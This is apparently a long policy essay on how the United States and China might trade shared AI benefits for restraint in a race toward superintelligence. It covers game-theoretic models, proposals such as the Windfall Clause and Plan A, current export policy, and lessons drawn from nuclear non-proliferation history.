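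In the first, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive technology. It can't use a secret discovery without revealing that it cheated, and if its research causes a failure, the leader finds out and ends the deal. If the laggard would benefit from cheating, the leader refuses to share at all. But even without inspections, the laggard is better off not cheating when transformative AI is probably many rounds away, or when failures are likely or very damaging. In those cases, it would spend a lot on research and run a large risk of exposure for a small chance of winning.

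In the second version, the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered. The laggard couldn't check a promise to share after each discovery, so the leader instead promises to share one older discovery every few rounds. This can also work, but an honest leader may go so long without a discovery that it has nothing left to share. The laggard can't tell bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. The deal is most likely to work when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, their benefits are moderate, and each has only a small chance of being transformative AI.

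These versions show that a deal doesn't always need perfect verification. But cheating might be easier in practice than it is in these versions. A government could use secret AI for espionage, where nobody would notice the benefit, and a small, careful project might cause no accident that outsiders could see.

### Whether restraint needs a payment at all

If racing is dangerous enough, states might hold back for their own sake. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, describe a 2016 paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman as the foundation for this kind of analysis. In the 2016 paper's model, teams choose how much care to take, and the chance of disaster depends on their abilities, their hostility to each other and what they know. Knowing more about a rival can make disaster more likely. Stafford and Trager explain that teams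 then know exactly what they have to beat, and the slightest lead wins everything.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race that unfolds over time, so states can learn more about a technology by waiting. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) later found that a race is usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely.

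Abraham and her colleagues model two countries that choose between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. When the advantage of being first is larger than the perceived risks of speeding up, both tend to speed up, even though both might do better by agreeing not to. When the risks are larger, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) similarly finds that risks that accumulate as AI advances could create conditions for cooperation.

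#### The self-defeating race

Katzke and Futerman make the boldest case that restraint doesn't require sharing benefits. They argue that each way of racing without provoking a war undermines the reason to race. A rival that doesn't understand what superintelligence could do won't attack, but it isn't racing either. A secret project wouldn't alarm anyone, but a project this big couldn't be kept secret. A rival that expects to win has no need to attack, but then the race is close and the leader has no time to spare for safety. They add that even a safe victory could end American democracy, because the few people who controlled the system would have the same decisive advantage over their own country as over its rivals.

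Katzke and Futerman give an example in which each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*. It can expect 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. These are equal when *q* is one ninth, so holding back is better if the state thinks the other is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

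In another of their examples, which is much less encouraging, the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that it would lose control of a superintelligence it built. It thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and it considers that outcome just as bad, so it builds. To hold back, it would have to be more than 90% confident that China would do the same. If the danger of war raised the risk of building from 10% to 30%, that threshold would fall to 70%.

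The trust needed could therefore be small or very large, depending on how dangerous a government believes the race to be. Katzke and Futerman have a good reply to people who think superintelligence would make its owner supreme, because the same belief makes the race look dangerous. Their argument is less persuasive to a government that expects AI to bring a large but ordinary advantage and sees little risk of losing control.

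#### The self-interested moratorium

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe has to look before states prefer to pause. In their model, racing makes a state more likely to win but gives the winner's system a 15% chance of escaping control. There are four possible situations:

- Both states race, because each is more afraid of losing than of catastrophe.
- Each pauses if it expects the other to, and races if it doesn't.
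- The leader pauses, but the laggard races to overtake it.
- Both pause whatever the other does.

*C* is the harm from a catastrophe, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1, *W* is the winner's advantage, and *P* is the leader's chance of winning if both pause. With fairly low uncertainty about the technology, their formula implies that the laggard will keep to a mutual pause only if, roughly, *C* ≥ 5.18 × *W* × *P* − 1. The leader's threshold is no higher, so whether the pause can hold depends on the laggard's.

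| Leader's chance of winning | Lowest *C* for a stable pause if the loser gets nothing (*W* = 1) | Lowest *C* if the loser gets 0.3 (*W* = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 80% | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Giving the loser a payoff of 0.3 has a large effect. Between equals, a pause becomes stable even if catastrophe is slightly less bad than winning is good. This result is the best formal support for using shared benefits to encourage restraint, as long as sharing changes the loser's payoff.

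In this model, a weak laggard is harder to restrain than a strong one, which is the reverse of the invented illustration. The only downside to racing in the model is the added risk of catastrophe, and a laggard that will probably lose runs little of that risk by hurrying. In the illustration, a weak laggard had to spend 10 on a race it would probably lose. The illustration seems closer to the truth for a real project costing hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the laggard can catch up cheaply by stealing the leader's work.

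The model's "pause" is also closer to an agreement to develop superintelligence slowly and safely than to a moratorium. When both states pause, one of them still wins, with no risk of catastrophe. Under a real moratorium nobody would win, which might suit the laggard better and the leader less.

#### Setting a safe pace

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), examines when two companies would slow down without any government making them. They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

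Each company chooses its speed at every moment, from a stop to full speed, while safety improves at a steady rate of its own. A disaster can happen only while the most advanced system is ahead of safety, and it permanently ends both companies' profits. A company's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

The result depends on how likely disaster is once capabilities get ahead of safety. The table assumes the simplest case, a constant risk, and uses the profit figures from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples. Full development speed is set to 1, and the risk is measured as a rate per unit of time.

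| Speed of safety progress | Companies always race | They may race or keep to a safe pace | Racing no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Risk below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Above 1 |
| 0.9 | Risk below 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.2 | Above 0.2 |

In the middle column, the companies can get stuck in a race that both would rather avoid. They can also both keep to a safe pace, because each knows the other will race if it does. The threat of a renewed race sustains this restraint without the payments used elsewhere.

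When safety research moves faster, companies will hold back at a lower level of risk. This suggests that sharing safety research could encourage restraint while requiring little sacrifice, although some of that research would reveal how a frontier system works.

Secrecy makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Companies use new models internally before they release them, and rivals may see only the released ones. If the delay between internal use and release is six months and safety advances at half of full speed, a company that secretly races gains three months of full-speed progress before anyone can respond. In the middle range of risk, a long enough delay makes cheating worthwhile. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators who work inside companies and report on unreleased systems.

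Payment and fear of disaster can also substitute for each other. In the invented illustration, a laggard with a 20% chance of winning needed a payment of 8 to stand aside. If its expected loss from disaster in the race were more than 18, instead of 10, it would stand aside without payment. Convincing a government that the danger is real may therefore cost less than paying it, but the government will naturally be suspicious of a rival that presents evidence of danger while asking it to stop.

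### What the models leave out

Most of these models have only two players, although the one by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman allows for more. Suppose a third state is also racing in the illustration and the leader pays only one laggard to stop. The race goes on, so the disaster cost may not fall, and the pair saves only the 10 that the laggard would have spent. If the laggard's exit raises the third state's chance of winning by more than about seven percentage points, the leader and the laggard are worse off together than if they had both raced. Roussel and colleagues infer from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's results that extra players would also make a moratorium harder to sustain.

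Private firms do much of the research, but most of these models treat each country as a single decision-maker. Abraham and her colleagues assume that governments guide the pace of development. Stafford and Trager treat a company's technology as its government's if that government has better access to it than the rival government does, for example because it controls exports. In their model, a government can "share" by lifting export controls. Handing over a company's trade secrets would be much harder, because the US government would have to buy or take them, and the company would then have less reason to make the next discovery.

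Domestic politics makes promises less reliable. A grim trigger works because both sides care about future rounds. At a discount factor of 0.95, a benefit of 1 a round is worth about 20. If there is also a 20% chance each round that a new government will abandon the deal, it is worth only about 4. Roussel and colleagues note that American presidents face elections every four years and may put short-term advantage ahead of the country's long-term interests.

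The models also leave out status. A government may want to lead in AI because leading matters to its public or to its idea of the country, and a payment for coming second might feel like an insult. In the illustration, if the laggard counted the humiliation of standing aside as a loss of 15, it would demand 23 instead of 8, which would still allow a deal. At anything over 30, the whole saving would be gone and no payment would suit both sides. Such a laggard might refuse technology offered as compensation for giving up but accept it as an equal partner in a joint programme.

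## Choosing what to share, and with whom

A benefit can be valuable enough to persuade a country to show restraint and still be the wrong thing to offer. China might want advanced chips more than anything else the United States could share, but it could use them to build the systems it had promised not to build. Access to American models would help China less in a race, but the United States could end that access as soon as it no longer needed the deal.

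Dennis and colleagues divide benefits into resources for building AI (chips, data, skilled people and training methods), access to finished AI, and money. Knowledge about making AI safe and a vote in joint institutions also belong on the list when the aim is restraint. The same questions apply to all of them:

1. Is it worth enough to the recipient?
2. Can the giver withdraw it if the recipient breaks the deal?
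3. Does it help the recipient build what it promised not to build?
4. Who owns it?
5. Can the giver promise it credibly?

| Benefit | Worth to the recipient | Can the giver withdraw it? | Does it help in a race? | Who owns it? | Can the giver promise it credibly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | High, with enough power and engineers | No | Yes, a lot | Chipmakers, until they sell them | Yes, by delivering them |
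| Cloud computing | High | Yes | Yes, unless someone checks its use | Cloud companies | Weakly |
| Training methods | High for a rival, low for a country without chips | No | Yes, a lot | AI companies | Yes, by publishing them |
| Remote access to a model | High for most countries | Yes, within minutes | Somewhat | AI companies | Weakly |
| A model to download | High | No | Somewhat | AI companies | Yes, by releasing it |
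| Money | Whatever the giver pays | Only future payments | Yes, if it buys chips and staff | Taxpayers or shareholders | A lump sum, yes; instalments, weakly |
| Safety knowledge | Moderate | No | Sometimes | Companies and researchers | Yes |
| A vote | High for a rival | Depends on the rules | Little | Governments | Yes, if the recipient can block changes |

No benefit does well on every question. The main conflict is between withdrawal and credibility. If the giver can withdraw a benefit when a recipient cheats, it can also withdraw it from an honest recipient, which makes the promise to share less credible.

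### Why remote access is weak reassurance

Suppose a hospital in Shanghai uses an American model over the internet. The hospital sends a question, the model runs in an American data centre, and only the answer comes back. The company running the model can refuse dangerous requests or close the account. Dennis and colleagues recommend this kind of controlled access as a starting point, because nobody can recall a powerful model once people have downloaded it.

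China would have to trust the company and the US government not to close the account without cause. If it expected a 25% chance of being cut off each year, it could expect only about four years of access on average, even if the United States had promised twenty. The threat of a cut-off would also grow as hospitals and businesses built their software around the model. China has reason to expect a cut-off, since in January 2025 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic excluded it from their main services.

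The leader could strengthen the promise by leaving an encrypted copy of an older model with a third country, which would release it if the recipient lost access without a proven breach. The recipient would lose the newest models, but its hospitals could keep working. The copy would have to be too old or too specialised to help build a frontier system.

Remote access also helps laggards in a race more than it used to, because they can use a frontier model for their own AI research or train their own models on its answers. A company could try to block both uses, but AI research is hard to tell apart from ordinary programming.

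### Chips, money and safety knowledge

Chips have the opposite problem. Once a chip is delivered, the recipient no longer has to trust the giver to keep a promise, but chips are also the scarce input that most limits on frontier AI rely on. Renting out computing power would be safer, and Dennis and colleagues suggest that cloud companies could classify customers' jobs to check that nobody is training a high-risk model. But the recipient would again depend on a service that the giver could switch off. Chips with built-in controls might eventually avoid both problems, though the technology needs much more research.

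Money is the most flexible benefit. A government can spend it on vaccines or on its own chip industry, and money it receives for vaccines frees other money for chips. An alternative is to give the recipient shares in AI companies. Dennis and colleagues describe a possible public fund that would buy shares in companies across the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends internationally. If American companies won the race, those shares would be worth most just when China needed compensation for losing. But China would probably want a neutral country to hold them, because Western governments could freeze its shareholdings as they froze around $300 billion of Russia's central bank reserves in 2022.

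Safety knowledge is the easiest benefit to share with a rival. The United States already gives China data on satellite positions, because a collision in orbit could harm both. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues propose a joint AI safety project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They warn that companies might not provide enough access, and that the project could draw safety researchers away from the laboratories where they are most needed.

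Safety knowledge is a weak bargaining chip, though. The United States is safer if China can control its own AI, so it would want to share much of this knowledge even without a deal, and a threat to withhold that knowledge wouldn't be very believable. Some safety research also makes AI more useful. For example, training models on human feedback was partly a safety technique, and it helped turn them into successful products.

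### A rival and everyone else

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the European Union 5%. That leaves about 5% for everyone else. Closing the gap would be expensive. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026.

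China is therefore the only country that the United States clearly needs to compensate for not racing. A suitable package of benefits would contain little that helps China build frontier AI and a lot that the United States couldn't easily take back. Shares held by a neutral country, joint safety work and a veto over changes to the agreement fit that description better than chips or remote access.

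Other countries can help in different ways:

- **Supply.** The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make chips or the equipment needed to produce them, and could refuse to sell to a state that broke the agreement.
- **Hosting.** The Gulf states have the energy, land and money for large data centres.
- **Legitimacy.** An agreement with India, Brazil and African countries behind it would look less like two great powers dividing up a technology.

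Most of these countries can't build frontier AI alone, so paying them not to would waste the money. They need a reason to enforce the rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative expects that such countries will have to either depend on American or Chinese AI or be weak without it, so reliable access could be worth a lot to them. Price also matters, because in January 2025 a year of ChatGPT at $20 a month cost at least a fifth of the average annual income in low-income countries.

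A package for these countries can make a deal with China harder. If the United States offers a Gulf state chips in return for keeping those chips away from China, it is using benefits to compete with China. Chinese officials may see the next offer of benefit-sharing as part of that competition. This would be less of a problem if the recipients were enforcing a limit that also applied to the United States.

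### From shared profits to shared rules

The earliest well-known design, the Windfall Clause, dates from 2019. AI companies would promise to give away part of their profits above a very high threshold, such as 1% of world output. If world output is $110 trillion, a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1.1 trillion. Companies give up little by promising early, when few of them expect to earn that much. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* similarly argues for early deals in general, on the grounds that people who don't yet know how strong they will be tend to share more evenly.

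Dennis and colleagues think companies would be more likely to keep such promises if they were legally binding from the start. OpenAI's history supports this. It once capped investors' returns, with any excess going to a non-profit, but dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Even a binding Windfall Clause wouldn't secure restraint, though, because the recipients promise nothing in return. At most, it would make losing the race less harmful.

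Cullen O'Keefe, who also worked on the Windfall Clause, later proposed a bargain between governments in *Chips for Peace* (2024). Members would regulate dangerous frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems, and stop non-members from undercutting them. Recipients could choose among subsidised models, help with adapting them, computing power reserved for running them, training and cash. A country that broke the rules would risk losing access to chips and AI software.

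O'Keefe recognises that a member could leave and take shared chips or model weights with it, so the benefits have to be useful to members but stop if they defect. This favours cloud services and remote access, which recipients have most reason to distrust. The threat of expulsion also depends on American allies controlling the chip supply. They and the United States contribute over 90% of the supply chain's value, but China is trying to build its own. The threat therefore works better on Kenya or Brazil than on China, and its effect on China will probably weaken as Chinese chips improve.

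Michel Justen, whose work Dennis and colleagues cite, proposes offering benefits to rivals as well as allies. For example, the United States could give China specialised AI for defending against cyberattacks or biological weapons. In return, China would stop some high-risk development and stop trying to steal American models. Both sides would move in small steps. China could halt its programme without dismantling it, and restart it if the United States broke the deal. That would protect China at first, but after three years idle, the programme would restart far behind.

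A state can also offer limits on its own conduct in exchange for other states' restraint. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, begin with a small drug company whose AI found 40,000 potential toxins within hours, including the nerve agent VX. They conclude that self-regulation by companies and professions isn't enough when people gain more from a harmful act than they lose through disapproval. For military technologies, they see strong precedents for two kinds of international regime: arms control with verification, and non-proliferation combined with rules on how states that have the technology may use it. Under the second, a country that gave up frontier AI would get some protection from those that kept it, which might matter more than cheap software. But the country would have to believe that a state with superintelligence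 would still obey the rules.

### A pause in return for a seat

In January 2026, the research organisation Forethought published the philosopher William MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*. The paper proposes that the United States promise in advance to stop frontier AI development for a month once AI begins to speed up technological progress dramatically. A panel of experts would decide when that point had come. Other countries that verifiably stopped too could send delegates to a convention, which would draft treaties on AI, new weapons, resources in space and other problems.

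The main benefit offered is therefore a say in the rules. The United States would give up little by pausing for one month if it still had a lead of several months. But MacAskill expects it to keep the final say, and its power could grow quickly after the pause. He suggests the convention could agree on ways to enforce the treaties, perhaps including joint development of AI.

MacAskill describes such a project in more detail in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and eight other founding countries would hold 15% between them. Countries that stopped training frontier models outside the project would get cheap but restricted access to its AI, trade in AI products, a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their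 sovereignty, and a share of the project. Countries that didn't stop would lose all trade related to AI.

MacAskill also plans for the possibility that the United States breaks its word. Leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and no one could unlock it unless two thirds of the founders agreed. Major decisions would need the support of two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes, but the United States could make ordinary decisions alone.

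These protections would do little for China, the only rival able to race, because it isn't a founder. The plan reserves 10% of the shares for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. China would get slightly less than 1%, too little for a seat on the board unless it bought more. It would give up its frontier programme for a small dividend and a promise from countries that held all the kill switches. The project therefore looks like a poor offer to China, though a reasonable one to Canada.

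### Plan A and the enforced tie

In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which recommends "Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, explains the steps. The two governments find nearly all existing AI chips, take control of the supply of new ones, and move both into data centres that each side can inspect. They set a ceiling on AI capability and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use AI systems of that level to work on safety. Other countries accept the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to AI and a share of the wealth it produces.

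Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that companies should publish nearly everything about how they train AI, while keeping customers' conversations private. Other companies and countries would then catch up, which he wants. Most other designs withhold training methods because a laggard could use them to race. Under Plan A, a laggard that knew the methods would still need to train its models in inspected data centres. In return for taking part, China would mainly get an end to the American lead.

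This makes Plan A the most direct answer to the commitment problem, because China wouldn't have to fall behind and hope the United States kept sharing the benefits. It also requires a much bigger sacrifice from the United States, which would have to believe racing was dangerous enough to justify giving up its lead.

Sharing methods would also help anyone with hidden chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that 1.5% of existing chips might escape detection. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year, then in a little over two years the hidden chips could do as much as all existing chips can do now. The inspected projects would also have advanced by then, and the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But it could start to catch up once the inspected projects paused.

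If the deal collapsed, both countries could race faster than before because they would have more chips. Plan A therefore includes ways for each to destroy the data centres that the other built after the deal, for example by putting Chinese ones in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, when their governments have interests of their own. Vulnerable data centres could also tempt a country to seize or destroy them during a false alarm. This is a serious problem, very similar to the one that makes sabotage a poor deterrent.

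The plan is also vague about how countries would settle disputes. In the discussion of the critical review *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a defender of the plan called it "relatively structureless" and accepted that countries would have to handle many questions case by case. The plan's creators put the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

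### What the United States and China offer now

American policy has mostly restricted AI resources. The government began limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment in 2019 and to advanced AI chips in 2022, and tightened the rules several times afterwards. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion rule", which capped exports of computing power to most countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended replacing it with another system of country tiers that would treat India, Israel and Poland better. It also recommended using chips as leverage in deals with undecided states, but warned that overly strict controls would cut American companies off from major markets.

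In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program, which promotes packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. The same month, CNAS (2025) advised the government to keep building data centres with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to stop them overtaking the United States in computing power. OpenAI's own programme, OpenAI for Countries, builds data centres and adapts the company's products to local needs. OpenAI and the participating countries share the cost. The Decoder notes that the strategy still centres on American leadership.

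China offers infrastructure, products and training. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, it named shared benefits as a basic principle and promised to help poorer countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Chinese companies also release strong models that anyone can download.

| Offer | What the recipient gets | Main conditions | Must it limit its own frontier AI? |
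|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program | Chips, models and applications | Payment and compliance with export controls | No |
| American chip licences | Advanced chips | Rules on who may use them and where | No |
| OpenAI for Countries | Data centres and adapted products | Shared funding | No |
| China's Global AI Governance Initiative | Infrastructure, products and training | No formal ones, though China gains influence | No |
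| Chinese open models | Models to download | At most, the terms of a licence | No |

None of these offers is made in exchange for the kind of restraint a bargain would need. The safeguards that CNAS recommended for the Gulf come closest, but they are meant to protect the American lead. Access to open models can't be conditional in practice, because a company can't take the models back from a country that starts to race.

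Relaxing chip controls might be the most valuable thing the United States could offer China, and it wouldn't require taking anything from Nvidia, which wants to sell there. But it would also help China race, so it would make sense only if data centres were inspected. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. He didn't ask China to limit frontier development in return. Having already made this concession, the United States has less to offer in a later negotiation over restraint.

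The aid on offer is also small. An American partnership announced in 2024 pledged $100 million to expand access to AI in developing countries. At their 2026 rate, the biggest American technology companies spend that much on computing clusters in about 80 minutes.

### The case against sharing

The simplest objection to sharing is that it arms a rival. Even a medical model saves money that the rival's government can spend on chips, and a general model can help its engineers or its hackers. Moving scarce chips abroad could also slow American research. A government that expects to win safely therefore has a good case for keeping its chips and methods. The case is weaker if it expects a close and dangerous race, because then it needs its rival to slow down too. Choosing benefits carefully can reduce the risk but not remove it, so inspections also have to ensure that the rival isn't using the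 benefits to race.

Sharing may also be unnecessary. Dennis and colleagues point out that prices are falling and that people in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models. If China or India will get much the same AI through the market, neither will give up much for it. A benefit is useful in negotiations only if the recipient can't get it elsewhere, and such benefits are usually more sensitive.

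Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, worry more about the recipients. They argue that sharing shaped by American and Chinese rivalry is likely to concentrate power further and leave poorer countries dependent. They cite global health as a precedent, because poorer countries provide genetic samples for research but usually don't get the benefits, such as products for use in a pandemic. They would rather those countries bargained together, perhaps led by India, whose huge market gives it influence over American companies.

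O'Keefe answers that recipients should take the lead in deciding which benefits they want and be included from the start. Refusing help also wouldn't make most of these countries independent, since few could afford to build frontier AI. Both replies are fair, but a giver that wants to enforce restraint will still prefer benefits it can withdraw, and those are the most likely to create dependence. Local training, downloadable models and data centres under local control would do more for independence but less to enforce a deal.

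Payment for restraint can also reward threats. In the earlier illustration, a laggard that raised its chance of winning from 20% to 30% could demand 14 more for standing aside. A government could spend up to that much on improving its chances just to be paid more. One response is to offer the same benefits to every country that accepts the limits, as MacAskill's project does with its reserved shares, though a rival that could win the race would probably want more.

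Finally, governments may promise things that belong to private companies. The US government could pay other countries from taxes or relax its own export controls, but shareholders might sue if it promised a company's models or methods. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that everyone has a moral claim to benefit from transformative technology, whoever invented it. It contrasts the family that kept its design for obstetric forceps secret for over a century with Volvo, which let other carmakers use its three-point seat belt without paying royalties.

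That is a good argument for spreading the benefits of AI widely, but it doesn't settle who should pay for them or how to keep companies investing. It also complicates offering benefits in exchange for restraint, because if everyone is entitled to a benefit, it is hard to justify taking it away from a country's citizens when their government breaks an agreement.

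## What nuclear technology sharing achieved

Governments have tried before to limit a dangerous technology while sharing its benefits. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. From 1953 it offered other countries reactors and training, and in 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union included a promise to share civilian nuclear technology in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Of the three, only the treaty led most countries to forgo nuclear weapons.

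### The Baruch Plan

The Baruch Plan would have given the international authority control of raw materials as well as dangerous nuclear work. Countries could still have done safer work, such as making isotopes for medicine. Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations, added that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

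The Soviet Union insisted that the United States eliminate all its bombs before a less intrusive control body was set up, according to the Arms Control Association. Washington refused, and the talks broke down. Boudreaux and colleagues, as described by Hatz, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. Moscow had some reason to think so, because the United States would still have known how to build bombs after scrapping its own, while Soviet scientists would have had to stop before they learned.

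The benefits were also poor compensation, because nobody had yet generated electricity from a reactor, while a bomb was within Soviet reach. The Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Meanwhile, Congress had effectively banned releasing sensitive data even on industrial uses, through the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. The Act also cut off Britain, which had helped build the first bombs.

### Atoms for Peace

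By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had the bomb, so American secrecy had achieved little. That December, President Eisenhower proposed to the UN General Assembly that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for use in farming, medicine and electricity generation. Congress relaxed the secrecy rules in 1954, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957.

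The shared stock of material stayed small. Instead, the United States made separate agreements with dozens of countries, supplying research reactors, fuel and training, partly to compete for their friendship. Eisenhower also wrote in his diary that the United States could give up two or three times as much material as the Soviet Union and still improve its relative position.

Recipients promised to use what they received for peaceful purposes, but they didn't have to promise never to build a bomb by other means. A country could accept an American reactor, use it only for research and start a separate weapons programme. Inspection was also patchy, and the IAEA had no common standard for it until 1961.

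### How sharing entered the treaty

By the end of 1966, the two superpowers had agreed that a treaty should ban the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to countries that lacked it. Stafford and Trager recount that many of those countries objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. The objectors included several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 capable of building a bomb within a decade, so a treaty without them would have achieved little.

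The superpowers began revising the draft Non-Proliferation Treaty in the second half of 1967. Under Article III, countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA inspections, which must not hamper their economic or technological development. Article IV commits all parties to "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The UN General Assembly approved the text in June 1968.

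American intelligence had warned that as many as 15 countries had reasons to acquire nuclear weapons. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), only five more countries have built them since the treaty: Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. South Africa later gave its weapons up. That is a good record, but the warning may have been too pessimistic, and countries with reasons to want nuclear weapons don't necessarily build them.

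### Whether the treaty was a trade

Stafford and Trager treat the NPT as a working example of the bargain in their model, in which states get civilian technology in exchange for restraint. The researcher Dane Swango disagrees. He argues that when the United States ratified the treaty, it hadn't committed to helping the countries that renounced the bomb, and that it was willing to share technology with some that didn't join. In his account, which Miller (2015) summarises, the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India from getting nuclear weapons. Miller also describes a rival explanation, in which each superpower learned that client states with their own bombs would need its protection less.

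Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian nuclear help was essential to winning over the countries that had to give something up. They quote Swango himself, who accepts that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies demanded something in exchange for joining.

Both sides could be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Swango's evidence concerns what the superpowers wanted, while Stafford and Trager's concerns what other countries asked for. But a trade also requires suppliers to withhold technology from countries that don't accept the terms, and on this point Swango's argument is stronger for the early years. When the treaty took effect in 1970, a country could still get a reactor without signing it.

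### India's test and the suppliers' response

India used civilian nuclear assistance to develop a nuclear explosive. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor. The United States provided the heavy water needed to run it and trained more than a thousand Indian scientists and engineers. India promised to use the reactor peacefully but never joined the NPT, which it considered discriminatory. It extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion in the Rajasthan desert. The Indian government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and so denied that it had broken its promise.

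Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but it couldn't take back the reactor, the plutonium or the training. India's promise of peaceful use had also been too vague to clearly rule out nuclear explosions, because in the 1950s and 1960s American scientists had proposed using them to dig canals and harbours.

The main suppliers began meeting in 1975 to agree on export rules, and became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group. In 1978 the United States made most nuclear exports conditional on inspection of all the recipient's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The whole group adopted that condition in 1992. This was a large improvement on Atoms for Peace, because a country importing under these rules could no longer keep a separate, uninspected reactor for making bomb material.

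Gibbons (2020) argues in *Supply to Deny* that the new conditions made nuclear aid an effective reason to join the NPT. Her case studies include Indonesia, Japan and Egypt, which joined partly to get technology from Western suppliers. On this evidence, the treaty was much more like a trade after 1974 than when countries first signed it.

The suppliers didn't always keep to their own rules. In 2008, at American urging, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the requirement to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors. The United States wanted India as a partner, partly to counter China. India had refused the treaty and built the bomb, but it could now import civilian nuclear technology again. This made the original bargain look worse to countries that had kept it.

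### What the statistics show

*Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009) tested whether sensitive nuclear help makes a country more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Kroenig defined sensitive help as assistance with designing or building a bomb, the supply of significant amounts of weapons-grade material, or assistance with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. He excluded ordinary reactors, uranium mining and scientific exchanges.

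His data cover 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He used a hazard model to estimate how sensitive help changed a country's risk of acquiring the bomb at any given time, after allowing for the country's wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances. Such help raised the risk by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. When he compared recipients only with the most similar non-recipients, the increase was more than 1,200%.

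The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and only three of those, China, Israel and Pakistan, had received sensitive help. The margin of error in the main model puts the multiple between about two and 28. But the result held when Kroenig removed each of the three countries in turn.

Even countries that received sensitive nuclear help often didn't build a bomb. Of the 12 recipients Kroenig lists, including Japan, Brazil, Egypt and Algeria, nine had no bomb by 2000, though North Korea tested one in 2006. The classification can be debatable. Kroenig describes Egypt as a country that couldn't find a supplier, but his list includes French help to Egypt with plutonium separation from 1980.

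In 1958 Israel had a small research reactor and an atomic energy commission. France then built it a large reactor and a plutonium plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained its scientists and let them watch French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967. China also helped Pakistan with an enrichment plant, and Chinese technicians stayed until it was fully operational, so Pakistani engineers learned things that weren't in the blueprints.

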